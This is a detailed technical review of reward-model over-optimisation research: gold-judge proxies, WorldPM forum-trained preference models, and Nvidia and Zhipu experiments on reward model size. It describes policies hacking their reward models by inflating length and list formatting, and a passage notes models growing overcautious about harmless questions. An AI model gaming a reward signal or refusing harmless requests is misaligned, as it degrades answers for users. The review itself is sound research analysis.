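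Aouad and colleagues tested the part of the formula that concerns training data. The gold judge was a 70B reward model from Nvidia's Nemotron series, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used it to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score reached as the number of answers increased. With noise-free labels, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 97–99% of the variation in these highest scores (R²). With realistic noise, which reversed about a third of the labels, it explained 95–96% for the two smaller proxies.

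In the older account, a developer looks for the peak of a curve whose coefficients depend on the data in some unknown way. Under the revised law, the useful amount of optimisation should grow with log(pM). Each extra unit of KL divergence requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons, and for best-of-N sampling the number of candidates worth drawing grows in proportion to the number of comparisons. The returns are small, since √(log M) rises by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

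The formula also has no term for the size of the reward model. In the theory, a larger reward model can get closer to the ceiling, but only more data can raise the ceiling. This is probably too strict for real reward models, which learn a great deal about answers in pre-training. Such a model can learn something about many unseen answers from a single comparison, and the theory accounts for this only loosely, through p. The revised law describes only the ceiling, so Gao and colleagues' curves are still needed to describe how the gold score falls when a policy is optimised too far.

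An R² of 99% does not settle whether √(log M) or plain log M is the better fit, because the two curves have almost the same shape over this range. For the 0.6B proxy with noise-free labels, √(log M) had an R² of 0.992 and log M had 0.990. With noisy labels, log M fitted the 0.6B results slightly better. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fitted better when the labels were noise-free. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, which had R² values of 0.571 and 0.803.

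Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest training set covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy instead of training one, so the law remains untested in the kind of training where over-optimisation does the most damage.

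### Flaws that the judge shares with the proxies

Of 30,000 answers to the riddle, Gao and colleagues' 12M proxy scored one about a pothole highest. The gold judge gave that answer 0.55, compared with 0.48 for "A sponge", so the pothole answer counts as an improvement in the experiment.

A gold judge is itself a flawed reward model, and proxies trained on its labels can learn the same flaws. A policy that exploits a shared flaw raises both scores, so the curves show progress that a person would not see. The true peak is therefore likely to come earlier than the gold score suggests. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want. In a forum post about the paper, *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, leogao added that this mismatch plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty of giving an AI system the right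 objective.

The problem could also distort the comparison between sizes. The largest proxy had 3B parameters and came from the same GPT-3 family as the 6B judge. It may have had a lower β partly because it was better at imitating that judge, including its quirks. Bai and colleagues' human data avoid this problem but have a related one. The 52B test model that gave lower scores to the small preference models was the same size as the 52B preference model they were compared with, and was pre-trained on the same data.

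Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much shared pre-training matters. They pre-trained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220M to 3B parameters, changing only the random seed. They then trained each one five times on the same preference data, which gave 25 reward models per size and task with nearly equal test accuracy. When one reward model picked the best of N answers, others from the same pre-training run rated its choice higher than those from different runs did, even at the largest size. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that Bai and colleagues' split may understate reward hacking, since both halves used models pre-trained on the same data.

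Combining reward models from different pre-training runs helped only partly. On a summarisation task, answers chosen by five such models together beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a single 3B model. But all five shared some flaws. About 8% of answers in the human comparisons for a helpful assistant contained lists, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers did. Summaries also doubled in length. A gold judge that also favoured lists would have scored the increase in lists as an improvement.

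The choice of judge also changed the results. Eisenstein and colleagues scored their policies with a larger T5 model trained on the same preference data as the proxies, and again with PaLM 2, a Google model not trained on that data. They found more reward hacking with PaLM 2 as the judge, and win rates fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. The T5 judge, which shared the proxies' training data, had made the policies look better than they were.

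Aouad and colleagues took their judge and proxies from different model families, which should reduce the overlap. How much it helps depends on how often the two make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judge whether claims are true. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the rate at which both accept the same false claim is

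p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are uncorrelated, both are wrong 0.5% of the time. A correlation of 0.3 raises this to about 2.5%, so the less accurate model fails to catch about half of the better one's mistakes.

In one set of measurements, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but lowered the rate of shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another set, the rate of shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The measurements used true-or-false claims rather than preference judgements, so the figures may not carry over to reward models.

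A larger judge may not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accurate models are more likely than inaccurate ones to make the same mistakes as each other, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more similar as their capability rises. If the gold judge and the proxies both improve, their remaining errors may therefore overlap more. This problem affects any experiment that relies on a learned gold judge, including a 2026 study of creative writing.

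Even a judge that agrees well with people can give a misleading picture of over-optimisation. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) compared human labels with simulated ones. GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 65% of the time, almost as often as the annotators agreed with one another (66%). Policies over-optimised against reward models trained on the human labels, but not against those trained on plain GPT-4 labels. Over-optimisation reappeared when the team used 13 differently prompted simulated annotators and reversed a quarter of their choices at random. Gao and colleagues' labels also lacked this noise, so with human labels the decline could well begin sooner than their curves show.

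## Preference models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters (WorldPM)

Gao and colleagues used a synthetic judge because human comparisons are expensive. Internet forums have collected such comparisons for years through votes on replies. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained preference models with 1.5B, 7B and 72B parameters on 15 million comparisons from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. The team, from Alibaba's Qwen group and Fudan University, wanted to know whether preference models improve with size and data as steadily as language models do. Researchers at Anthropic had pre-trained preference models on forum votes in 2021, but mainly to see how many human labels this would save.

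### From votes to comparisons

For each forum question, the team randomly picked two replies with different scores and labelled the higher-scoring one as chosen and the other as rejected. A reply's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one if the person who asked the question accepted it. In one pair, the question was whether every continuous function on the rational numbers extends to a continuous function on the real numbers. The chosen reply, with 16 votes, gave a counterexample, and the rejected reply, with 6 votes, gave a condition for the extension to exist. Most questions have only one reply and so produce no pairs.

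Models trained only on margins of one or two votes did about as well on most tests as models trained on margins of 11 votes or more. The narrow-margin models scored lower on RewardBench (79.9% against 85.2%) but higher on RM-Bench, a test of chat, code, mathematics and safety (75.2% against 71.1%).

To choose a forum, Wang and colleagues trained a 7B model on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites. The table shows accuracy in per cent. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers.

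| Training data | Chatbot Arena votes | Questions with known answers | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 77.0 | 60.7 |
| StackExchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
| StackExchange, mathematics board only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 83.3 | 75.0 |

Models trained on StackExchange data beat those trained on data from the other two sites on every test. Training on its mathematics board alone worked about as well as training on the whole network, even on Chatbot Arena votes, so the model learned much that did not depend on the subject.

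Label quality probably explains much of the difference between forums. Wang and colleagues discarded pairs that an existing 72B reward model ranked differently from the voters. With this filtering, the RewardBench score from training on Quora data rose from 69.0% to 85.4%, while the score from StackExchange data rose only from 84.4% to 84.9%. They attribute this difference to StackExchange's stricter moderation. They kept the unfiltered votes for the main experiment because a model trained on filtered data would learn the filter's preferences.

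### Three kinds of judgement

The three models started from Qwen2.5 language models and were trained on each comparison once. During training, the team measured their Bradley–Terry loss on 12 test sets. Loss also reflects confidence, so it can change while accuracy stays the same.

Three of the test sets contain deliberately flawed answers, some with an inserted factual error and others well written but off topic or incomplete. Loss on these sets followed a power law at all three model sizes, so each doubling of the training data cut it by about the same percentage. This matters for reward hacking because a policy in training can learn to produce polished but empty answers on its own.

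Six test sets with known answers cover coding, mathematics, general and scientific knowledge, and following instructions. The 1.5B model failed to generalise to any of them. The 7B model improved a little on simple programming exercises and instruction following, but its loss rose on harder sets, including the graduate-level science questions of GPQA. The 72B model improved on all six. Wang and colleagues call this emergence, meaning an ability that appears only in large models. The experiment used only three sizes, so it cannot show where between 7B and 72B the ability appears, or how suddenly.

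The last three test sets record subjective preferences: votes from Chatbot Arena, expert annotations from Nvidia's HelpSteer2, and GPT-4's judgements of helpfulness from the RMB benchmark. Loss on these sets soon levelled off or rose as the training data grew. The 7B and 72B models had similar results, which differed clearly from those of the 1.5B model.

The team reported safety results separately, and these were mixed. On RMB's harmlessness questions, loss fell for the 1.5B model, levelled off for the 7B model and rose for the 72B model. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models had become too cautious about harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as questions about weapons in a game.

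The 72B model's training loss also dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million comparisons, as its gradients spiked. Wang and colleagues describe this as a "moment of epiphany" in which the model found a more general way to represent preferences. A single drop in one run is weak evidence for that interpretation.

### Length and formatting

Wang and colleagues suspected that the subjective tests reward length and formatting, which their larger models had learned to discount. To check this, they measured each answer's length and counted its lists, headings and bold passages. If a feature has the value a in one answer and b in the other, then

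style gap = (a − b) / (a + b)

For example, 300 tokens against 100 gives a gap of 0.5. The team normalised these gaps and added them to the difference between the reward model's two scores:

adjusted gap = α × score gap + β × style gaps

Each style feature has its own weight β, which the team fitted to the labels in each test set. If the annotators prefer long answers, the adjustment adds this preference to every reward model's predictions, so a model that ignores length no longer scores lower for doing so. The team set every β to zero for the comparison without style control.

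Style control made a large difference on the Chatbot Arena and GPT-4 labels, and the difference grew with model size and training data. With style controlled, the 72B model did better than the 7B model except on GPT-4's labels, where it was still slightly worse. More training data still brought no improvement. On HelpSteer2, style control made very little difference.

Smaller and less trained models rely on style because it is an easy pattern to learn. StackExchange voters tend to favour longer replies, so a model that picks the longer one is often right. Very early in training, accuracy was already 82% on pairs where voters had preferred the longer reply, but only 57% where they had preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the first group then stayed roughly constant, while accuracy on the second rose with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Length and formatting always influenced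 the models' choices more than the voters', but this influence weakened with more data and more parameters.

The effect of size is clearest in models trained on HelpSteer2 alone, without forum data. On RM-Bench's chat answers with inserted errors, the 7B model scored 51.9%, barely better than guessing, and the 72B model scored 77.5%. With style control, the scores were 78.3% and 81.0%. Most of the larger model's advantage on this test therefore came from its lower sensitivity to style. The results without style control are more relevant to training a policy, because reinforcement learning uses the reward model's raw scores.

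The team also had the forum-trained models pick the best of 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and rated the picks on two benchmarks with AI judges. The 72B model picked shorter answers than the 7B model, and both models' picks got shorter during training. The Arena Hard judge is told to value concise answers. On that benchmark the 72B model was clearly better, with scores that kept improving until about 10 million comparisons. The AlpacaEval judge is told only to choose the best answer from a human perspective. Scores there closely followed length, and the 72B model came out ahead only after a correction for length. This is good evidence that the 72B model's judgement of open-ended answers had improved in ways that the static tests missed, at least according to AI judges.

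### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers would normally fine-tune a forum-trained model on comparisons of assistant answers before using it. Wang and colleagues did this with three collections: HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 comparisons), UltraFeedback (100,000) and RLHFlow (800,000). The table shows some of the accuracies, in per cent and with style control, for the smallest and largest collections. Each cell shows the accuracy without forum pre-training, followed by the accuracy with it.

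| Test | 7B, HelpSteer2 | 72B, HelpSteer2 | 7B, RLHFlow | 72B, RLHFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 63.3 → 64.9 | 64.8 → 66.7 | 66.2 → 66.8 | 68.1 → 68.9 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 71.0 → 71.6 | 69.9 → 77.2 | 79.0 → 80.2 | 79.4 → 83.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 63.6 → 66.5 | 70.2 → 75.0 | 68.0 → 70.3 | 79.0 → 79.3 |
| Code (RM-Bench) | 57.7 → 61.0 | 60.8 → 69.3 | 65.4 → 67.8 | 72.2 → 73.5 |
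| Flawed answers (OffsetBias) | 78.9 → 86.6 | 83.1 → 89.8 | 83.4 → 85.7 | 87.9 → 87.5 |

Forum pre-training helped most when human labels were scarce. After fine-tuning, the 72B pre-trained model scored about 2 points higher than the 7B one on Chatbot Arena votes and 3 to 9 points higher on mathematics, knowledge and code. Size therefore still helps slightly with subjective judgements.

When the preference models were fine-tuned on HelpSteer2 and used for best-of-64 sampling, forum pre-training raised the Arena Hard score from 65.9 to 70.3 at 7B and from 88.5 to 89.7 at 72B. These results cannot be used to compare reward model sizes, because each preference model chose among answers from a policy of its own size.

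The team also used 72B preference models to train QwQ-32B in Qwen's own pipeline. Training used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and rewards each one according to how far its score is above or below the group's average. Using a preference model pre-trained on forum data, rather than one without that pre-training, raised QwQ-32B's in-house scores by 7.9 points on code, 5.0 on instruction following, 4.6 on creative writing, 2.3 on mathematics and 1.1 on open questions. The paper's summary gives the gains as 4% to 8%, which fits only the first three. Public benchmarks showed smaller gains, such as 2.1 points on Arena Hard.

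Wang and colleagues point out that developers need reward models mainly for subjective tasks, because they can now check most other answers automatically. Model size helped least on these subjective tasks. But policies can also give false or incomplete answers to open-ended questions, and larger preference models were better at detecting such flaws.

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, tested a 72B WorldPM model as the reward model in PPO training. Some of them also worked on WorldPM. The mean score across four policies and 20 benchmarks was 55.8 before training, 58.1 with a 27B Skywork reward model and 59.0 with WorldPM. Their own POLAR reward models scored higher, with 61.1 at 1.8B and 62.7 at 7B.

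POLAR is pre-trained without votes, to recognise whether two answers came from the same language model. It then learns from human rankings. Unlike WorldPM, it also reads a reference answer when it scores. In a test on one policy, the pre-training accounted for 2.4 points of the 7B model's advantage over a conventional reward model, and the reference answers for 1.0. A different kind of pre-training can therefore help more than a tenfold increase in parameters.

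In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) used ordinary web text to train reward models. They cut mathematical web pages in two, and the models learned to score a passage's real continuation above continuations from other passages. Training on only 11 million tokens, compared with about 30 billion for WorldPM, raised a 3B model's RewardBench 2 score by up to 7.7 points. The model still scored only 36.2%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Part of the benefit of forum pre-training may likewise come from learning which text fits a prompt rather than from votes.

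### Verbosity or disagreement

If a preference for long answers fully explained the flat subjective results, controlling for style should bring the trends back. With that control, the 72B model moved ahead on some labels, but more training data still did not help. On Chatbot Arena votes, style control raised the fine-tuned models' accuracy by only 0.5 to 3.0 points, and the best of them still scored just 68.9%. HelpSteer2's labels hardly responded to style control and also showed no trend, which further weakens the explanation. Tests might reward other kinds of style, such as tone, but Wang and colleagues measured only length and formatting.

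A simpler explanation is that subjective labels are noisy. Besides capping a reward model's accuracy, noise in the labels hides differences between models. If a label is wrong with probability e, then

measured accuracy = e + (1 − 2e) × true accuracy

When e is 0.3, an increase in true accuracy from 80% to 85% raises measured accuracy only from 62% to 64%. This is consistent with the results for the fine-tuned models, where increasing model size added about 2 points on human votes and more on questions with known answers.

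Noise could also explain why loss sometimes rose. Suppose that 70% of people prefer answer A. A model that gives A a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.61. A model that gives it 95% has a loss of 0.93, which is worse than the 0.69 from guessing, even though the model picks the answer most people prefer. Larger or longer-trained models may have become overconfident. But the weight α in the style analysis rescales the scores, which should correct for overconfidence, and more data did not help in that analysis either.

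People may also disagree because they want different things. In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) studied 10,794 votes on creative and everyday questions from LMArena, the platform behind Chatbot Arena. Two annotators checked 50 of these comparisons and found both answers acceptable in more than 92% of them. Seven reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 59.0% to 84.1% predicted the votes with only 60.0% to 68.7% accuracy.

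The team then had GPT-4o write criteria for each comparison, some favouring one answer and some favouring the other. As a group, the criteria for winning answers looked no different from those for losing ones. For example, some voters wanted detail and others brevity. A 4B Qwen3 judge predicted 59.5% of the votes on new topics without the criteria and 86.2% with them. With the criteria, accuracy rose from 64.3% for a 0.6B judge to 90.3% for a 32B one. A 4B model that Jia and colleagues trained for this task reached 97.0%, slightly above GPT-4.1's 95.7%.

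Larger judges are much better at applying a stated criterion, but they cannot tell from two answers alone which criterion a stranger has in mind. The task is also easier in this test than in practice, because GPT-4o saw both answers when it wrote the criteria, so the judge only has to match a description to the answer it was based on.

Disagreement explains the HelpSteer2 result less well, since trained annotators followed guidelines and the labels went through consensus checks. StackExchange voters and people who rate assistants may value different things. The fine-tuning results give this explanation some support. Before fine-tuning, the 7B and 72B models scored about the same on Chatbot Arena votes. After forum pre-training and fine-tuning on assistant comparisons, the 72B model led by 1.7 to 2.9 points, even without style control.

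Results on creative writing suggest that some reward models also miss preferences that people share. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), from ByteDance and its collaborators, tests reward models on 1,800 pairs of texts without obvious errors. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three trained annotators preferred the same text. Scalar reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy, but a 7B generative model that reasons before choosing reached 81.8% on the English pairs, which no model could do if the labels were mostly noise.

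The researchers describe the pairs as matched for length, but in English the lengths of the chosen texts vary three times as much as those of the rejected texts, so the matching cannot be close. They also report that a 27B scalar model did no better than an 8B one. This is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the 27B model's English scores are identical to those of a 7B mathematics reward model in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

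*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares answers that differ mainly in how well they suit one user. On questions about society and culture, the InternLM2 reward models, which saw no information about the user, scored 55.8% at 1.8B, 75.0% at 7B and 67.1% at 20B. A 32B judge that saw the user's criteria agreed with human ratings on 97.5% of the pairs, so missing information probably limited the reward models more than their size did.

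*PRMB* (2026), a test built on counselling dialogues, shows a steadier benefit from size. Skywork reward models built on Qwen3 scored 62.1% at 0.6B, 67.5% at 1.7B, 70.7% at 4B and 72.3% at 8B. Counselling follows an established method, so these judgements may depend less on personal taste. The gains also shrink with size. InternLM2 gained 13.3 points between 1.8B and 7B, but only 1.2 between 7B and 20B. On both tests, InternLM2 made nearly all its gains below 7B, which fits WorldPM's finding that only the 1.5B model differed clearly from the larger ones on subjective preferences.

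## One policy trained against reward models of different sizes

The WorldPM experiments compared reward model sizes mainly on fixed tests. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (December 2025), Nvidia's team trained the same policy several times, changing only the reward model, and chose the largest it tried, with 72B parameters. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) called the gains from larger reward models modest. The gains the two teams found are closer than their conclusions suggest. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from what each team measured and how tightly it restrained the policy.

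### Nvidia's reward models

Nvidia's team trained scalar reward models on 82,000 comparisons in one pass, using the Bradley–Terry loss. About 10,000 comparisons came from HelpSteer2 and 36,000 from HelpSteer3, after the team dropped pairs that annotators had rated as equally good. For much of the rest, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote a prompt into a similar one with a different correct answer. A newer version of DeepSeek-V3 answered the rewritten prompt, and the older version answered the original. The older model's answer counted as the better one, whereas usually the stronger model writes the better answer. The rejected answer is fluent and looks relevant but answers the wrong question, so a reward model that scores by style gets the pair wrong. The team also tried asking strong models for subtly wrong answers, but this did not work.

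Four of the reward models started from Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, and a fifth started from WorldPM. The table shows their accuracy on RewardBench, in per cent.

| Starting model | Overall | Hard chat questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.0 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 93.2 | 87.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93.6 | 89.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.2 | 89.7 |
| WorldPM 72B | 94.1 | 86.4 |

The 72B model made about 40% fewer errors than the 7B one. Starting from WorldPM helped early in training, but the ordinary 72B model caught up and finished slightly ahead. This fits the earlier finding that forum pre-training helps most when human labels are scarce. The choice of starting model mattered about as much as doubling the size. A reward model built on the newer Qwen3 14B scored 91.7%, below the older 14B model and even the older 7B one. Nvidia's team suspects that Qwen3's training concentrated on mathematics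 and code at the expense of general preferences.

### Four reward models and one recipe

The policy in the size comparison was AceReason-Nemotron-7B, which Nvidia had already trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. The team trained it with GRPO against each of the four Qwen2.5 reward models, sampling eight answers per prompt. They used no KL penalty and did not reshape the reward model's scores. The reward model received only the final answer, without the reasoning. If the policy reached its length limit before finishing its reasoning, the reward model received the unfinished text and usually gave it a low score.

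The prompts came from the reward models' own training data, because unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. The team also removed prompts on mathematics and competitive programming, whose answers later training stages could check with a program. Leaving the mathematics prompts in had lowered accuracy by 2% on AIME25, a 30-problem competition exam.

The policy trained with the 72B reward model scored highest on ArenaHard with style control. This benchmark has 500 difficult user prompts, and a GPT-4 model compares each answer with a baseline. AIME25 accuracy was about 3% higher with the 72B reward model than with the 7B, a difference of roughly one problem on the exam. Results on code differed by less than 1%.

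A gain in mathematics is surprising when the training prompts contained no mathematics. Nvidia's team attributes such gains to less rambling and repetition, which lets the policy finish more solutions within its token limit. If that is right, a reward model that encourages long answers would produce smaller gains.

Training against the 7B reward model may also have made the policy somewhat worse. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that the policy scored 69.0% on AIME24 and 53.6% on AIME25 before this training. After training against the 7B reward model, in separate runs with added safeguards, it scored 64.6–66.0% and 51.2–53.2%. The comparison is rough because the two papers may have used different test settings, but it suggests that part of the 72B model's lead came from avoiding this damage.

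### Longer answers as a warning sign

The policy trained against the 7B reward model scored much better on ArenaHard without style control than with it. Its reward tended to rise as its answers grew longer, whereas answer length stayed much more stable with the 72B reward model. The smaller model's bias toward longer answers was a minor flaw on a fixed test, but the policy trained against it learned to write longer answers.

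GRPO can make such a flaw worse because it divides each answer's distance from the group's average score by the group's standard deviation. If eight answers are about equally good but the longer ones score a few hundredths higher, the division enlarges those differences to the same scale as real differences in quality, and the policy learns to write longer answers.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that standard GRPO doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on ArenaHard, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A method that rescales rewards to discourage unnecessary length kept the average at 1,178 tokens and still raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8, so the improvement did not require the extra length.

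Hard problems can need long solutions, so growth in length is not always a fault. In a later stage of training, Nvidia's team deliberately allowed longer reasoning, and accuracy on the hardest AIME problems rose from 30% to 40%. Growth is a warning sign when nothing else improves. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that checking and correcting generative reward models for length bias before training often failed to prevent this problem. Its developers instead monitor answer length during training and recalibrate the reward model when answers grow without becoming more successful.

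Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) also found in *DRT* that a larger judge led to shorter answers. They trained an 8B vision-language model to reason in compact notes. A Qwen3 judge compared each attempt with a reference solution, counting the steps that matched and any useful steps the attempt added. With the rest of the training fixed, replacing an 8B judge with a 235B one shortened the average output from 449 to 207 tokens and raised accuracy from 63.5% to 67.2%.

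With a 14B judge, accuracy was already within one point of the best in that comparison, but the policy wrote 80% more than the one trained with the 235B judge. Xu and colleagues explain that matching steps to a reference is fairly easy, while telling a useful step from filler takes a better judge. A stronger judge does not always lead to shorter answers, though. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, accuracy was 67.5% and the average output was 260 tokens.

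### Stabilisers for a noisy reward model

Nvidia's early runs with the 7B reward model collapsed quickly. The team found three changes that helped:

- **A KL penalty** keeps the policy near its starting point, as in InstructGPT.
- **Sequence-level loss** gives every answer the same weight. Token-level loss gives every token the same weight, so a 2,000-token answer counts four times as much as a 500-token one. If long answers win, token-level loss strengthens the push towards length.
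- **Reward shaping** limits the effect of extreme scores. The team normalised the scores within each group and applied the tanh function, which keeps every result between −1 and 1. An answer 2.5 standard deviations above average receives 0.99 instead of 2.5, while one 0.3 above average still receives 0.29.

The table shows the best checkpoint of each run before any collapse. The 7B and 72B rows use different policies, so only rows with the same reward model are comparable.

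| Reward model and set-up | Training steps | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, style control | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, KL penalty, token-level loss | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| 7B, KL penalty, sequence-level loss | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 53.2 |
| 7B, all three stabilisers | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 51.2 |
| 72B, all three stabilisers | 500 | 90.0 | 89.1 | 73.8 |
| 72B, no stabilisers | 600 | 91.0 | 89.4 | 75.0 |

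With the 7B reward model, sequence-level loss improved both ArenaHard scores. Reward shaping allowed another 400 steps and raised the ordinary ArenaHard score by 2.1 points, but the style-controlled score fell by 0.8 and AIME25 by 2.0. Some of the extra training apparently optimised style. All three 7B runs used the KL penalty, so comparing them doesn't show how much the penalty contributed.

Training against the 72B reward model worked slightly better without the stabilisers. Nvidia's explanation is that larger reward models remain accurate on answers unlike their training data. Their scores therefore contain fewer misleading outliers to suppress, and there is less reason to keep the policy near its starting point. The results support leaving the stabilisers out for this policy and reward model. They are weaker evidence about the effect of reward model size, because the 72B runs trained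 a different and much stronger 8B policy.

The size comparison used the recipe without stabilisers for every reward model. This made the test consistent but put the small reward models at a disadvantage, because a developer who chose a 7B reward model would normally add the stabilisers. The gap in practice is therefore probably smaller than the one Nvidia measured.

Even with the 72B reward model, training made Nvidia's 8B policy worse at following precise instructions. The policy's ArenaHard score rose by 20 points, but its score on IFEval fell from 70.8% to 50.1%. IFEval uses a program to check whether answers obey exact instructions, such as a word limit. The team attributed the drop to an overlap between training and test prompts, and to a conflict between the qualities people like and strict obedience to instructions. A later training stage with automatic checks reversed the drop.

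Nvidia's next recipe used a larger reward model but brought back some restraints. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes training with a 235B generative reward model and a KL coefficient of 0.03, thirty times the value in the 7B runs. The KL penalty was meant to preserve abilities from other training stages. The team also adjusted rewards for length and gave a bonus to good, concise answers, because token use otherwise grew rapidly. This stage lasted about 30 steps, compared with about 800 in the earlier recipe, and had a negligible effect on instruction following. Because so much changed at once, that result can't be attributed to the larger reward model alone.

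### The older result

Hou and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, trained more than 20 models, with policies and reward models of 9B, 32B and 200B parameters. In their main comparison of reward model sizes, they trained a 9B GLM4 policy against a 9B and a 32B reward model.

Each reward model covered all kinds of task, learning from comparisons for general chat and from correct-or-incorrect labels for problems with a definite answer. The data was about 40% chat, 30% mathematics and 30% code. The team trained the policies mainly using PPO with a KL penalty and normalised, clipped rewards.

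Before this training, the policy averaged 50.7% across five benchmarks of mathematics, science, code and general knowledge. Training with four sampled answers per prompt raised the average to 52.3% with the 9B reward model and 53.5% with the 32B one. With 16 answers per prompt, the averages were 53.0% and 53.6%. The larger reward model's advantages of 1.2 and 0.6 points were modest, but so was the total gain from training. With four answers per prompt, the policy gained 2.8 points with the 32B reward model and 1.6 with the 9B one, so the gain with the larger model was about three quarters bigger.

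On AlignBench, a test of open-ended answers in Chinese, the policy trained against the 9B reward model scored higher than the one trained against the larger model. Hou and colleagues suggest that human preferences are harder to learn by adding parameters, and that the larger reward model had fitted noise in the labels. They also found that most benchmark scores improved early and then levelled off, although the reward kept rising.

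Larger policies gained less from a fixed reward model. With the 32B reward model, the average gain on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 4.4% for the 9B policy to 1.9% for the 200B policy. The gains also shrank with the 200B reward model, so the reward model's small size cannot fully explain the decline. A larger policy starts with fewer mistakes to correct, which would reduce its gain even with a perfect reward model. Gao and colleagues had also found, using a synthetic judge, that a larger policy gained less but was no easier to mislead.

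In newer work, Raychev and colleagues trained policies from 0.6B to 8B parameters against a fixed generative reward model. When the reward model gave only a verdict, larger policies reached higher quality. When it reasoned before giving a verdict, the 8B policy reached the highest peak but began to decline after about 130 steps. The 4B policy peaked at about 320 steps, and the two smallest peaked near the end of the run. A larger policy can therefore reach higher quality but need training to stop earlier. Raychev and colleagues caution that these curves do not show why the decline came sooner.

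### Where the two studies agree and differ

A third experiment comes from *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, in which Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 13B Tülu 2 policy with PPO against a 13B and a 70B reward model. The table lists their results beside those of the other two experiments, with the smaller reward model first.

| | GLM4 policy, 9B → 32B | Tülu 2 policy, 13B → 70B | AceReason policy, 7B → 72B |
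|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH: 51.4 → 53.5 | GSM8K: 53.0 → 58.0 | AIME25: about 3% higher |
| Code | 24.0 → 24.3 | 47.7 → 47.3 | Within 1% |
| Open-ended answers | AlignBench: better with 9B | AlpacaEval 2: 26.1 → 26.7 | ArenaHard with style control: best with 72B |
| Restraints | KL penalty, normalised and clipped rewards | KL penalty | No KL penalty or reward shaping |

All three teams found that a larger reward model added a few points in mathematics and almost nothing in code, but their results for open-ended answers differed. No experiment has isolated the cause of that difference, because the studies vary in several ways at once, including the range of reward model sizes. Nvidia's largest reward model was ten times the size of its smallest, while Hou and colleagues' main comparison covered less than a fourfold increase.

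Style control may explain some of the disagreement. Nvidia's 7B reward model also looked considerably better before the team controlled for style. If Hou and colleagues' smaller reward model, the 9B, favoured longer answers and AlignBench rewarded them, its advantage on that benchmark could be partly due to length. Their paper compares answer lengths between PPO and GRPO but not between reward model sizes, so this is a guess.

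The mix of tasks also affects how easy it is to spot a weak reward model. Hou and colleagues' main benchmarks have known answers, so a policy cannot earn points on them by padding. Nvidia used its reward models for open-ended prompts and measured the result partly on ArenaHard, where padding can raise the score. But size can matter even when answers are easier to check. *Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026) reports training a 7B vision-language policy with judges of several sizes. On one set of visual questions, the policy's score rose from 69.1% before training to 80.1% with a 7B judge, 85.9% with a 14B judge and 88.0% with a 32B judge.

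Noisy data can cancel the benefit of a larger reward model. Ivison and colleagues saw the five-point gain in mathematics when they trained their reward models on UltraFeedback, a set of comparisons labelled by GPT-4. When they used a broader mixture of data, the 70B reward model led by only half a point. They suspect that noisy StackExchange comparisons in the mixture hurt the larger model more because it had more capacity to fit them. Hou and colleagues give a similar explanation for AlignBench. Nvidia's data may have avoided the problem because the team removed ties and added pairs that penalise judging by style.

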